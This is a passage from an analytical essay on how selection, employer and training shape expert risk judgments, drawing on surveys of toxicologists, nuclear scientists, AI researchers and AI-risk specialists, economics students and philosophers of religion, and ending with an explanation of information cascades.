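On the general question, answers in Canada were almost the same across employers. In Britain the gap reversed, with industry staff trusting animal tests more than academics did, and Neil and colleagues report a smaller reversal in the United States. Canada and Britain have figures for both the general question and the cancer question, and in both countries agreement fell most among industry staff on the cancer question. It fell by 26 points in Canadian industry and by 13 in Canadian universities. In Britain it fell by 22 points in industry and rose by 2 in universities.

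It can be consistent to trust animal tests in general but doubt a positive result for cancer, though a cynic might say that industry toxicologists trust the tests until one threatens a product. Laboratories give animals very large doses, which can cause tumours by damaging tissue in ways that small doses would not. Among the British toxicologists, 86% agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate human risk for reasons of this kind. If a test often gives false positives but seldom misses a real carcinogen, its negative results are better evidence than its positive ones. The public, by contrast, agreed more often with the statement about cancer than with the general one (82% against 60% in Canada).

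Industry toxicologists may hold the technical objection more often because it suits their employers, or because they do more product testing and have seen more results they consider false alarms. The British survey counts against employers' interests as the only explanation. Men were more likely than women to agree with the general statement, and women were more likely than men to agree with the one about cancer. Industry and academic toxicologists differed in the same way. More of the men worked in industry, but the difference is too small to explain gaps of ten points or more between the sexes.

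British academics also gave higher risk ratings than industry staff to hazards that have little to do with animal tests. They were over 15 percentage points more likely to call suntanning, alcoholic drinks and nuclear reactors a moderate or high risk. The gap was also over 15 points for medicines and workplace chemicals. A drug company might prefer its staff to be relaxed about medicines, but it has no stake in their views on sunbathing, so the pattern fits a general difference in how readily people worry. Gender can explain only a little of it. Women gave higher ratings than men to most hazards and made up 38% of the academics who replied, against 23% of the industry staff. But even if women were 25 points more likely than men to call a hazard moderate or high, this would produce a gap of only about 4 points between academics and industry staff.

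The effect of employer was also no larger than that of country. On the cancer question, each group of British toxicologists was 12 to 21 points less likely to agree than its Canadian counterpart, and British academics were slightly less likely to agree than Canadian industry staff. Toxicologists in both countries could read the same journals, so national habits or national selection into the profession may matter as much as employer.

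For *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024) surveyed the public in German-speaking Switzerland and European specialists who assess chemical risks to health. The online surveys examined how the two groups differ over animal tests and the methods that might replace them, such as tests on cells and computer models. The researchers conclude that specialists' own perceptions may slow the move to newer methods, since specialists associate more uncertainty with them. The study covered a wider range of tests than the earlier surveys but did not repeat the comparison between employers, for which the surveys of 1988 to 1994 remain the main evidence.

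### Judging the same results

Respondents asked about "chemicals" in general may imagine different chemicals and doses. The Canadian and British surveys therefore also gave toxicologists a summary of four real experiments that exposed male and female rats and mice to a substance identified only as Chemical B. It was bromoethane, which is used to make other chemicals. The toxicologists graded the evidence of cancer in each experiment on the scale that the US National Toxicology Program used for its own verdicts.

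Only eight people in each country matched the official panel's grades on all four. Respondents who disagreed with the panel did not consistently rate the evidence as weaker. For male mice, where the panel had called the evidence equivocal, 59% of the Canadians and 64% of the British thought it was stronger. For male rats, more respondents rated the evidence weaker than the panel did than rated it stronger. So these toxicologists' relaxed view of chemicals in general does not seem to come from a habit of dismissing tumours in the data.

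To look for traits that went with particular answers, Slovic and colleagues averaged each Canadian toxicologist's ratings of the 38 hazards into an index of perceived risk. People with a high index were somewhat more likely to think that Chemical B probably causes cancer in humans (a correlation of 0.19) and to rate a second substance, Compound E, as toxic (0.24). In the British survey the corresponding correlations were about 0.14. These correlations are weak and account for only 2 to 6% of the variation in answers. The indexes correlated much more strongly with vaguer opinions, such as the belief that most chemicals cause cancer (0.44 in Canada) and the belief that society has seen only "the tip of the iceberg" of chemical risk (0.42 in Britain). A general inclination to worry could thus affect an answer more when the question supplied no data, as is usual when people are asked for the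 probability of an unprecedented catastrophe.

Toxicologists in the Canadian survey who rated one hazard as high-risk tended to rate others that way too. Ratings were positively correlated for 96% of the 703 pairs among the survey's 38 hazards. Those who saw a high risk in nuclear power, for example, also tended to see one in chemical pollution (correlation 0.50) and even in street drugs (0.32). Participants in the forecasting tournament described earlier showed the same tendency across AI, biological and nuclear risks. Some of this may be only a habit of choosing higher ratings, but that habit would distort a field's average estimate as much as real worry would.

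Risk ratings were also correlated with political outlook. Canadian toxicologists who rated risks higher were more likely to say that people in authority abuse their power (a correlation of 0.25) and that treating people more equally would solve problems (0.20). The public's risk ratings were correlated with much the same opinions. Across the 26 statements that both groups answered, the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.84. Toxicologists worried less than the public, but their worry was related to political outlook in nearly the same way.

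The link between politics and the technical judgments is less certain. When Slovic and colleagues combined the grades for the four Chemical B experiments, the best predictors of seeing strong evidence of cancer were being a woman, seeing a high risk in Compound E and in nuclear power, and *not* believing that authorities abuse their power. The last predictor is the opposite of the pattern in the general risk ratings. A statistical procedure chose these predictors from roughly seventy candidates, and if each candidate were tested separately, three or four would look significant by chance alone. The gender difference is easier to believe because women also gave higher risk ratings than men in the British survey.

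### Nuclear scientists

*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially those from nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Either group could claim to know more about the risk, since biologists know more about what radiation does to cells and engineers know more about how likely a container is to leak. But life scientists also saw more environmental risk overall and more strongly opposed imposing risks on people without their consent. Expertise about radiation cannot settle whether consent is necessary, so the disciplines probably differed in values as well as in knowledge.

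Scientists' views of nuclear risk varied with their employer, whatever their discipline. *Politics and scientific expertise* reports that scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. The federal government had built the nuclear weapons complex and was looking for somewhere to bury the waste, and a state would have to take it. Within government, each group of scientists held the view that suited its employer, although a scientist who distrusted the federal programme would also have had reason to work elsewhere.

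A later survey compared two more sharply opposed groups. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, questioned 872 staff of four US national laboratories, two of which work on nuclear weapons, and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an organisation long critical of nuclear programmes. All had at least a master's degree. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the four, paid for the data collection. Respondents chose among three models of how small doses of radiation affect cancer risk. In the threshold model, the effect is minimal below some dose. In the linear model, risk is proportional to dose, however small. In the supralinear model, small doses do disproportionate harm. The choice of model affects how thoroughly the government must clean up contaminated sites, and the researchers put the possible difference in cost at over a trillion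 dollars.

The threshold model, the least alarming of the three, was the most popular in both groups. It was chosen by 70% of the laboratory staff and 48% of the Union's members, so the odds of choosing it were about 2.6 times as high in the laboratories. The difference is substantial but smaller than the public quarrel between the two sides might suggest, since nearly half the members of an organisation of nuclear critics chose the answer that nuclear advocates prefer. In 2005, however, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model, which was not the leading choice in either group.

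Barke and colleagues also asked which model the government should assume when it sets safety standards. About half of each group (53% of the laboratory staff and 50% of the Union's members) chose a more alarming model than the one they thought most likely, and fewer than 1% chose a less alarming one. Among those who believed in a threshold, people with egalitarian views were more likely to recommend the supralinear model for policy, and people who wanted technical decisions left to experts were less likely to. A specialist who gives a high risk figure may therefore be stating what a prudent government should plan for, and a survey whose only question is "how big is the risk?" will mix such answers with best guesses.

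### Why one survey cannot identify the cause

Differences between employers could arise in several ways that a one-time survey can't distinguish. In the American toxicology survey, 22% of industry staff agreed with the cancer statement, against about half of everyone else. Suppose a third of toxicologists work in industry. If nobody ever changes their mind, this gap would appear if doubters were about two and a half times as likely to take industry jobs as people who accept the statement. If employers instead recruit without regard to opinion, and half of newcomers accept the statement, the gap would appear if industry work changed the minds of a little over half of those who accepted it. It would also appear if nobody changed their mind but those who accepted the statement were only 28% as likely as doubters to stay in industry, perhaps because companies promoted doubters instead. Weaker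 versions of all three together would fit equally well.

Barke and colleagues expected several causes to operate at once in their comparison: scientists choose organisations that share their views, peers influence one another, and the organisations' interests may also play a part. Selection is especially likely among the Union's members, because joining a campaigning organisation expresses an opinion, while scientists may also take a job at a national laboratory for the salary and equipment.

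The Canadian academics spent more time on research and on animal and cell experiments, and had less experience of risk assessment. The industry staff had more experience of product testing and of work with human subjects. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the affiliation effect was real, but that "sorting out the underlying causes from among the wealth of confounding factors" would need research designed for that purpose. Statistical adjustment for experience would not be enough. If years of product testing at a company change its toxicologists' views, comparing only people with equal testing experience removes part of the company's influence from the result. But if the people who wanted to do product testing were already less worried about chemicals, not adjusting for experience attributes their earlier opinions to the company.

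## Surveys of AI researchers and AI risk specialists

Some surveys about AI risk went to guests at a meeting about human extinction, some to staff of organisations that work on AI risk, and others to thousands of people who had published AI research on any subject. Respondents chosen for an interest in AI risk have usually given higher estimates than the broad samples of AI researchers, but the surveys also asked different questions.

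### Samples of people who work on the risk

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the study of threats to humanity's survival. It is run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to work out how they can do the most good. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, nine people said 70% or more, and nobody said less than 5%.

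The organisers noted that attendees had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One commenter objected more strongly, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of its most prominent members, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. The commenter guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that the point about invitations was fair for an event about existential risk, but that the memos had less influence than the commenter implied. The organiser said that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, though he or she did not have full data on this.

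The memos argued for more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. They could have influenced attendees' answers about which threats need more resources, but they were less relevant to the total risk. The choice of guests matters more for the 25% figure.

That choice could have raised or lowered the figure, compared with a fair sample of everyone who works on AI risk. Another commenter listed five groups outside the favoured cluster, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented. Inviting more academics would probably have lowered the average, but inviting more people from MIRI would probably have raised it.

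*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports estimates from participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008. Their median estimate was 19% for human extinction from all causes before 2100. For extinction caused by superintelligent AI the median was 5%, the same as for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology and five times as high as for nuclear war. According to a later online discussion, most participants worked on other hazards, such as asteroids and nuclear weapons, so few had an AI career to justify. But the conference attracted people who worried about catastrophes in general. The survey was also informal, and its medians exclude blank answers. Some blanks may have meant zero, in which case the published figures are too high.

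In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two survey questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four replied. Both questions asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but each named a different cause. The median estimate was 20% for too little technical research on AI safety and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

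The answers varied greatly by employer. On the second question, the median was 70% among the few respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those who named another employer. Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a failure like the one in the first question above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who replied from those organisations (58%) did so. Bensinger had first made the prediction in 2017 and thought opinion might have shifted since, but also suspected that the prediction had been too confident from the start.

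Another survey from the same year covered several of the same organisations, but its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, compared with 30% in Bensinger's survey. Its definition included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers. But it also went to more groups that do not mainly study advanced AI, and few of its respondents worked at MIRI. It offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's sample explains little of the gap, because leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer lowers that survey's median only to 26%. The remaining explanations are differences in the other respondents, the wording, the answer format and chance.

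### Samples of AI researchers

The largest survey to ask AI researchers in general about extinction took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and received 2,778 replies (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). These respondents had chosen to work on AI, which may have selected for optimism about it, but few had chosen it because they were concerned about extinction. Only 10% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

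Every respondent estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if someone built machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also received, at random, one of three questions about extinction. The table lists these questions alongside those from the specialist surveys.

| Survey | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 19% |
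| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Drastic loss of future value because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | None | 30% |
| Second specialist survey, 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" effects, such as extinction, assuming that such machines exist | None | 5% |
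| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | 5% |
| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

Each AI researcher was randomly assigned one of the extinction questions, so differences between the three medians come from the wording and not from the people. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked the general question, probably because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A 100-year limit should have lowered the answers,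 but the median stayed at 5%. Two surveys of similar people can therefore produce medians that differ by a factor of two because of wording alone.

The definition of "disempowerment" could matter more. The AI researchers' questions covered only disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction. The Summit's question covered any permanent disempowerment, and attendees disagreed about what that included. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another did not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed control to AI successors that share many human values. AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3% on a question that covered only extinction caused by AI by 2100.

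The AI researchers' question about the next 100 years is the closest match to the Summit's question. Its median answer was 5%, which was also the lowest answer anyone at the Summit gave. Some of the gap must come from the broader outcome in the Summit's question and from the two years of AI progress between the surveys, but selection alone could produce a gap this large. In the basic model described earlier, where one person in forty enters the field and $s$ is 1.5, a correlation of about 0.5 between belief and entry raises a median of 5% to 25%. A correlation that strong is not implausible for a meeting whose guests had both chosen the subject and received an invitation. The specialists' greater knowledge of the arguments could explain the gap equally well.

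Newer broad surveys do not yet provide a better comparison. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than AI Impacts' 2023 survey but had a response rate of only 4%, according to the *FAQ* that Katja Grace wrote for AI Impacts in October 2025 to defend the 2023 survey's methods. AI Impacts had repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results when the *FAQ* appeared. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a panel of experts who forecast the speed of AI progress. It first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The question had not asked for a plain probability, and the organisers reworded the result after a reader objected.

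Older surveys support a low median among AI researchers, though not exactly 5%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two of the same conferences. The respondents' median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

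### Who answers a survey

Even a survey sent to a broad group of researchers can have a self-selected sample, because people decide whether to reply. Grace and colleagues heard back from 15% of the people they contacted. If concern about AI makes researchers more likely to reply, this survey has the same kind of bias as a survey of specialists, though perhaps a smaller one.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected AI researchers' objections to the survey, mostly to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the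 invitation, as she usually does with requests from strangers, and speculated that junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard" were more likely to reply.

When Grace (2024) presented the results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter called lilly raised the non-response objection more directly. Lilly wrote that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. Lilly added that some medical journals will not publish a survey with a response rate below 60%.

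If worried researchers are $k$ times as likely to reply to a survey as other researchers, the odds that a respondent is worried are $k$ times the odds for researchers in general. Suppose 30% of all researchers are worried, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the worried ones are twice as likely to reply, the odds among respondents are 6 to 7, so 46% of respondents are worried.

In the actual survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The true share would be 29% if such people were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, 23% if they were twice as likely, and 17% if they were three times as likely. For the true share to be 5%, they would have to be almost twelve times as likely to reply.

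Nobody knows how much researchers' opinions about AI risk affected whether they replied, because those who did not reply did not reveal their opinions. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Another commenter replied to lilly that these differences were roughly 1.5-fold and that opinions about risk were unlikely to have a much larger effect, since the invitation described the survey as about progress in AI.

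This is a sensible guess, but response rates by employer or sex do not limit how much people's opinions can affect whether they respond. Someone who finds talk of extinction ridiculous has a direct reason to refuse, whereas a person's employer affects the decision mainly through factors such as free time. The researchers reduced the opportunity for such refusals by leaving risk out of the invitation and offering $50, a payment that substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. Some recipients could still have recognised the organisers or remembered earlier surveys, which had received wide publicity.

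About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, but another 492 people, like Dietterich, looked at the questions and left without answering any, compared with 2,778 who took part. Of the respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, that share would fall to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. This is an extreme assumption, since some of them must have left for ordinary reasons. But a moderate bias among the many people who never opened the survey would have the same effect if those who would give 5% or more were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest.

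AI Impacts argues that worried researchers cannot be responsible for the 5% median for extinction or severe disempowerment. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole sample, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the result, but it doesn't address sceptics who stayed away. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only twelve replied. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

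Other checks suggest that the bias is limited or even lowers the estimates. The median for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia, so the shortage of industry researchers can't have changed it much. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia had a higher median, 10%, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply. The 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate but the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes. Non-response bias could plausibly raise a true median of 3% or 4% to 5%, but it would have to be far stronger than any measured difference to make a rare worry look common.

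### Concern and familiarity with safety research

Specialists might give higher estimates because they know arguments that other AI researchers have never encountered. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether knowledge and concern are correlated. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship as Field.

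Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. In the detailed results, 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field's summary understates this familiarity by reporting that only 21% had heard of the idea.

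The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't.

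Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. If so, specialists' higher estimates partly reflect knowledge that other AI researchers lack, and teaching sceptics about the research should raise their estimates. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary than people who think the danger is imaginary. Familiarity and concern would therefore be correlated even if reading changed nobody's mind. They would also be correlated if people who found the first arguments weak stopped reading, as in the filter that Trammell described.

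The correlation is also weak. Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks overstated, and a handful of people could produce most of the correlation. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.6 and the academics 3.3. Those averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which is plausible for people who study the subject, this small group would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.2 between familiarity and agreement. Field's result might then mean little more than that safety researchers know the subject and take the risks seriously.

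Knowing a technical term is also different from understanding the idea behind it. About half of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will arise spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, so many of them must have accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that concern comes from ignorance of how AI systems work, and the survey would support that argument about as well as it supports Field's.

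Field also ran a small experiment that could in principle separate the two interpretations. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the warnings had an effect. Only 87 people completed enough of it to be useful, and reading for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for years of study. The experiment therefore rules out only a large and immediate effect of reading.

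Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger sample. Researchers who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking presumably improves predictions, but people may also think more about a subject because it worries them. Even if thinking caused the whole difference, it would multiply the odds by about 1.9, while going from 5% to the Summit's 25% means multiplying them by more than six. The rest would have to come from the wording, the later date, deeper study than most AI researchers have done, or the selection of people who make AI risk their career.

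## Studies that separate prior belief, training and conformity

A single survey of specialists cannot show whether they held their views before entering the field. Researchers can learn more by surveying people before they enter and again some years later, and doing the same with similar people who chose other careers. Any difference between the two groups at the start comes from selection. If the gap then widens, training or colleagues have probably changed the entrants' views.

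Imagine that students who will later work on some hazard put its probability at 15% on average, while their classmates put it at 5%. Three years later the averages are 20% and 7%. Both groups' estimates have risen by about 0.35 in log-odds, as they would if everyone had read the same bad news. The gap between the groups was 1.2 in log-odds at the start and is still 1.2, so selection accounts for all of it. In percentage points, the entrants' estimate rose by five and the classmates' by only two, which could be mistaken for evidence that the job made the entrants more worried.

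Researchers need the classmates as a comparison because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to work. They must still assume that the two groups' opinions would have changed equally if nobody had entered the field. That may be false if people who already worry about a hazard read more about it. Researchers also have to keep questioning those who drop out.

### Economics students

The best-known studies of this kind test whether economics makes people selfish or attracts people who are already selfish. In laboratory experiments, economics students had often kept more money for themselves than other students, and most economists blamed the teaching. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, tested this explanation with records from the University of Zurich. Each semester, every student could choose to give 7 francs to a loan fund for needy students,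 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, both, or neither. The records cover 28,586 students and 96,783 decisions over five semesters. Students made their first decision before their first lecture, so it shows how generous they were before any university teaching.

| Stage of study | Economics students who gave to at least one fund | Other students who did |
|---|---|---|
| First semester | 68.0% | 72.8% |
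| Basic stage (about two years, including the first semester) | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Doctorate | 61.3% | 60.6% |

Economics students were already almost five percentage points less generous than other students on the first day. The gap was nearly fourteen points in the main stage, but that stage contains a different set of people, so two years of economics lectures need not explain the increase. Many students fail the exam that leads to the main stage, and those who pass choose between business and economics proper, which Frey and Meier call political economics. In the basic stage, before this choice, 61% of the future business students had given to a fund, compared with 73% of the future political economists. The students who went on to learn the most economic theory therefore started out at least as generous as the average student, and nearly all of the selection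 came from those who wanted to study business.

Frey and Meier then compared decisions made by the same student, which removes any fixed difference between people. This comparison uses only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. Entering the main stage changed giving no more among economics students than among other students. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a relative fall of about 28% in the odds that an economics student gives. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of training, but not against a modest one.

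One part of the same analysis does fit a training effect. Other students became more likely to give after their first decision, while economics students did not. Frey and Meier take this to mean that the economics students stayed the same, but their odds of giving fell by about a third relative to other students. In the raw percentages, however, the gap between the groups shrank from 4.7 points in the first semester to about 3.4 in the rest of the basic stage, so neither figure is strong evidence.

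Comparison with other subjects also weakens the claim that studying economics makes students less generous. When veterinary students entered the main stage, their giving fell by about 8 points relative to arts students', slightly more than business students' did, yet few people would expect veterinary courses to teach selfishness. An effect of economics teaching at school is harder to rule out. Students from high schools that specialised in economics were 3.9 points less likely to give, and either selection or teaching could explain this. But excluding everyone who had studied economics at school did not change the results.

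Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used records of University of Washington students' donations and microeconomics courses. Economics majors gave less than other students, but the courses reduced giving only among students with other majors. According to a blog post by Guptara (2011), an introductory course made these students 2% less likely to donate, and an intermediate course made them 3.7 to 7.9% less likely.

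Perhaps the economics majors already had the attitudes that the courses encourage, so the courses had little left to change. If so, studying volunteers would understate the material's effect on other people. But the donations in Washington went to an activist group and a student lobby for lower tuition fees, so a refusal could have reflected a political opinion as easily as selfishness. A course that made students more sceptical of lobbying would have changed the donation records in the same way as one that made them more selfish.

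Experiments show that brief exposure to economic ideas can influence people. *Are economists selfish*, Bauman's review of the literature, cites one in which people who read a short statement about the social benefits of self-interest rated greed as more acceptable, even if they did not study economics. Frey and Meier cite an experiment by Blais and Young in which a ten-to-twelve-minute talk on the economic theory of voting lowered students' turnout in a Canadian election by 7 percentage points. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suspected that teaching influences students' opinions, perhaps without their noticing, but did not think earlier studies had shown this decisively. These experiments measured effects soon after exposure, while the Zurich records cover years of ordinary study, so an immediate effect that fades would fit both.

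### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion is a closer parallel to risk-focused careers than student donations are, because the trait that differs is a belief about a disputed question, and people who hold that belief have an obvious reason to take up the subject. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) brings together three earlier surveys, including the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Between 60 and 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12 to 24% of other philosophers. The odds that a philosopher of religion believes in God are 9 to 20 times the odds for other philosophers. Among new students in Zurich, the odds of giving to a fund differed by a factor of only about 1.3 between economics and other subjects.

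The theist majority among philosophers of religion has prompted the same dispute as the alarm among risk specialists. exapologist (2012) reports in *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* that philosophers were debating whether atheists in the field should become less confident and whether non-specialists should defer to the theists. The main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias could explain why so many specialists are theists. Self-selection alone could explain the majority if theists were 9 to 20 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in religion.

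De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion, recruited through a mailing list and blogs, why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. Of these, 61% were theists, nearly all Christian. Religious identity, experience or upbringing had drawn 44% to the subject, while 33% mentioned philosophical interest. Only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their views. Most of those with religious motives therefore wanted to understand their faith, and a field can become heavily selected for prior belief even when few people join it as advocates.

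Seventeen respondents had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, often as undergraduates, and thirteen had gone the other way. De Cruz emphasises that former believers made up a larger share of the atheists and agnostics (12 of 33) than former non-believers did of the theists (11 of 85). This difference does not mean that studying the arguments favours atheism, because many more people started as believers. If everyone else in these groups had always held their present view, 86 of the 118 began as believers and 32 as non-believers. About 14% of those believers lost their belief, while about 34% of the non-believers became believers.

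On the same assumption, the number of theists barely changed, from 86 to 85, so the theist majority among these people existed from the start and was not created by conversion. However, the figures rely on people's memories and omit anyone who lost their faith and then left the field. The higher rate of conversion among non-believers is not evidence for theism, because atheists who become religious gain a reason to specialise in religion, while other atheists may have none.

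Among philosophers in general, the balance of belief about God changes little once they have an academic career. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, compared the answers the same people gave to the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020. Theists went from 10.1% to 10.7% of the group, and atheists from 78.6% to 77.2%. These are net figures, so conversions in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The group also included philosophers of every speciality, most of whom had long since finished their training. If beliefs change mainly at university, as several of De Cruz's respondents described, a survey of established academics would miss the change.

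Earlier studies that De Cruz cites found that theists and atheists each judged arguments for their own position more favourably than the other group did. Two people can therefore read the same literature for decades without their views converging. De Cruz argues that self-selection alone gives no individual a reason to revise a belief. A philosopher who took up the subject because of a Christian upbringing does not learn from this that Christians reason badly about it. But someone who relies on the number of theists in the field, rather than on the arguments, does have a reason to give that number less weight.

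### Applying the design to a hazard field

Fellowships in AI safety and degree courses in environmental science would suit this design, because organisers can question applicants before teaching them. Comparing applicants with classmates who did not apply would measure selection into the field. Comparing accepted with rejected applicants a year later would measure the programme's effect, although selectors may have chosen people whose views were already changing. A programme with too many good applicants could avoid this problem by choosing between them by lottery.

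The required sample is modest. If estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds and each person's two answers correlate at 0.7, about 85 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 in log-odds, such as a rise from 10% to 15 or 16%. Field's reading experiment had about 85 usable participants across all four of its groups.

A rise among the accepted applicants could still come from learning about the hazard or from adopting the opinions of the people they spent the year with. De Cruz mentions an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen in which the second explanation seems likely. Cohen thought that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic ones, while most Harvard students rejected it. Presumably few students chose between the two universities on this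 basis, and both groups could read the same papers.

### Information cascades

People who each reason correctly can still end up agreeing for no good reason. Economists call one way this happens an information cascade. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be serious or minor, and each of a hundred people has one private clue that is right two times in three. They announce their opinions one after another without revealing their clues.

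1. The first person's clue indicates that the hazard is serious, so she says "serious".
2. The second person's clue also indicates "serious", and he agrees. If his clue had indicated "minor", the two clues would have cancelled out, and he would have gone with his own.
3. The third person's clue indicates "minor". She can infer that the first two clues both indicated "serious", and two clues outweigh one, so she says "serious" as well.
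4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "serious" whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

All hundred people may now say "serious", but their agreement is only as strong as the evidence from two clues, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the third. A cascade forms on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people there are. If they had written down their clues and counted them, they would almost never have been wrong.

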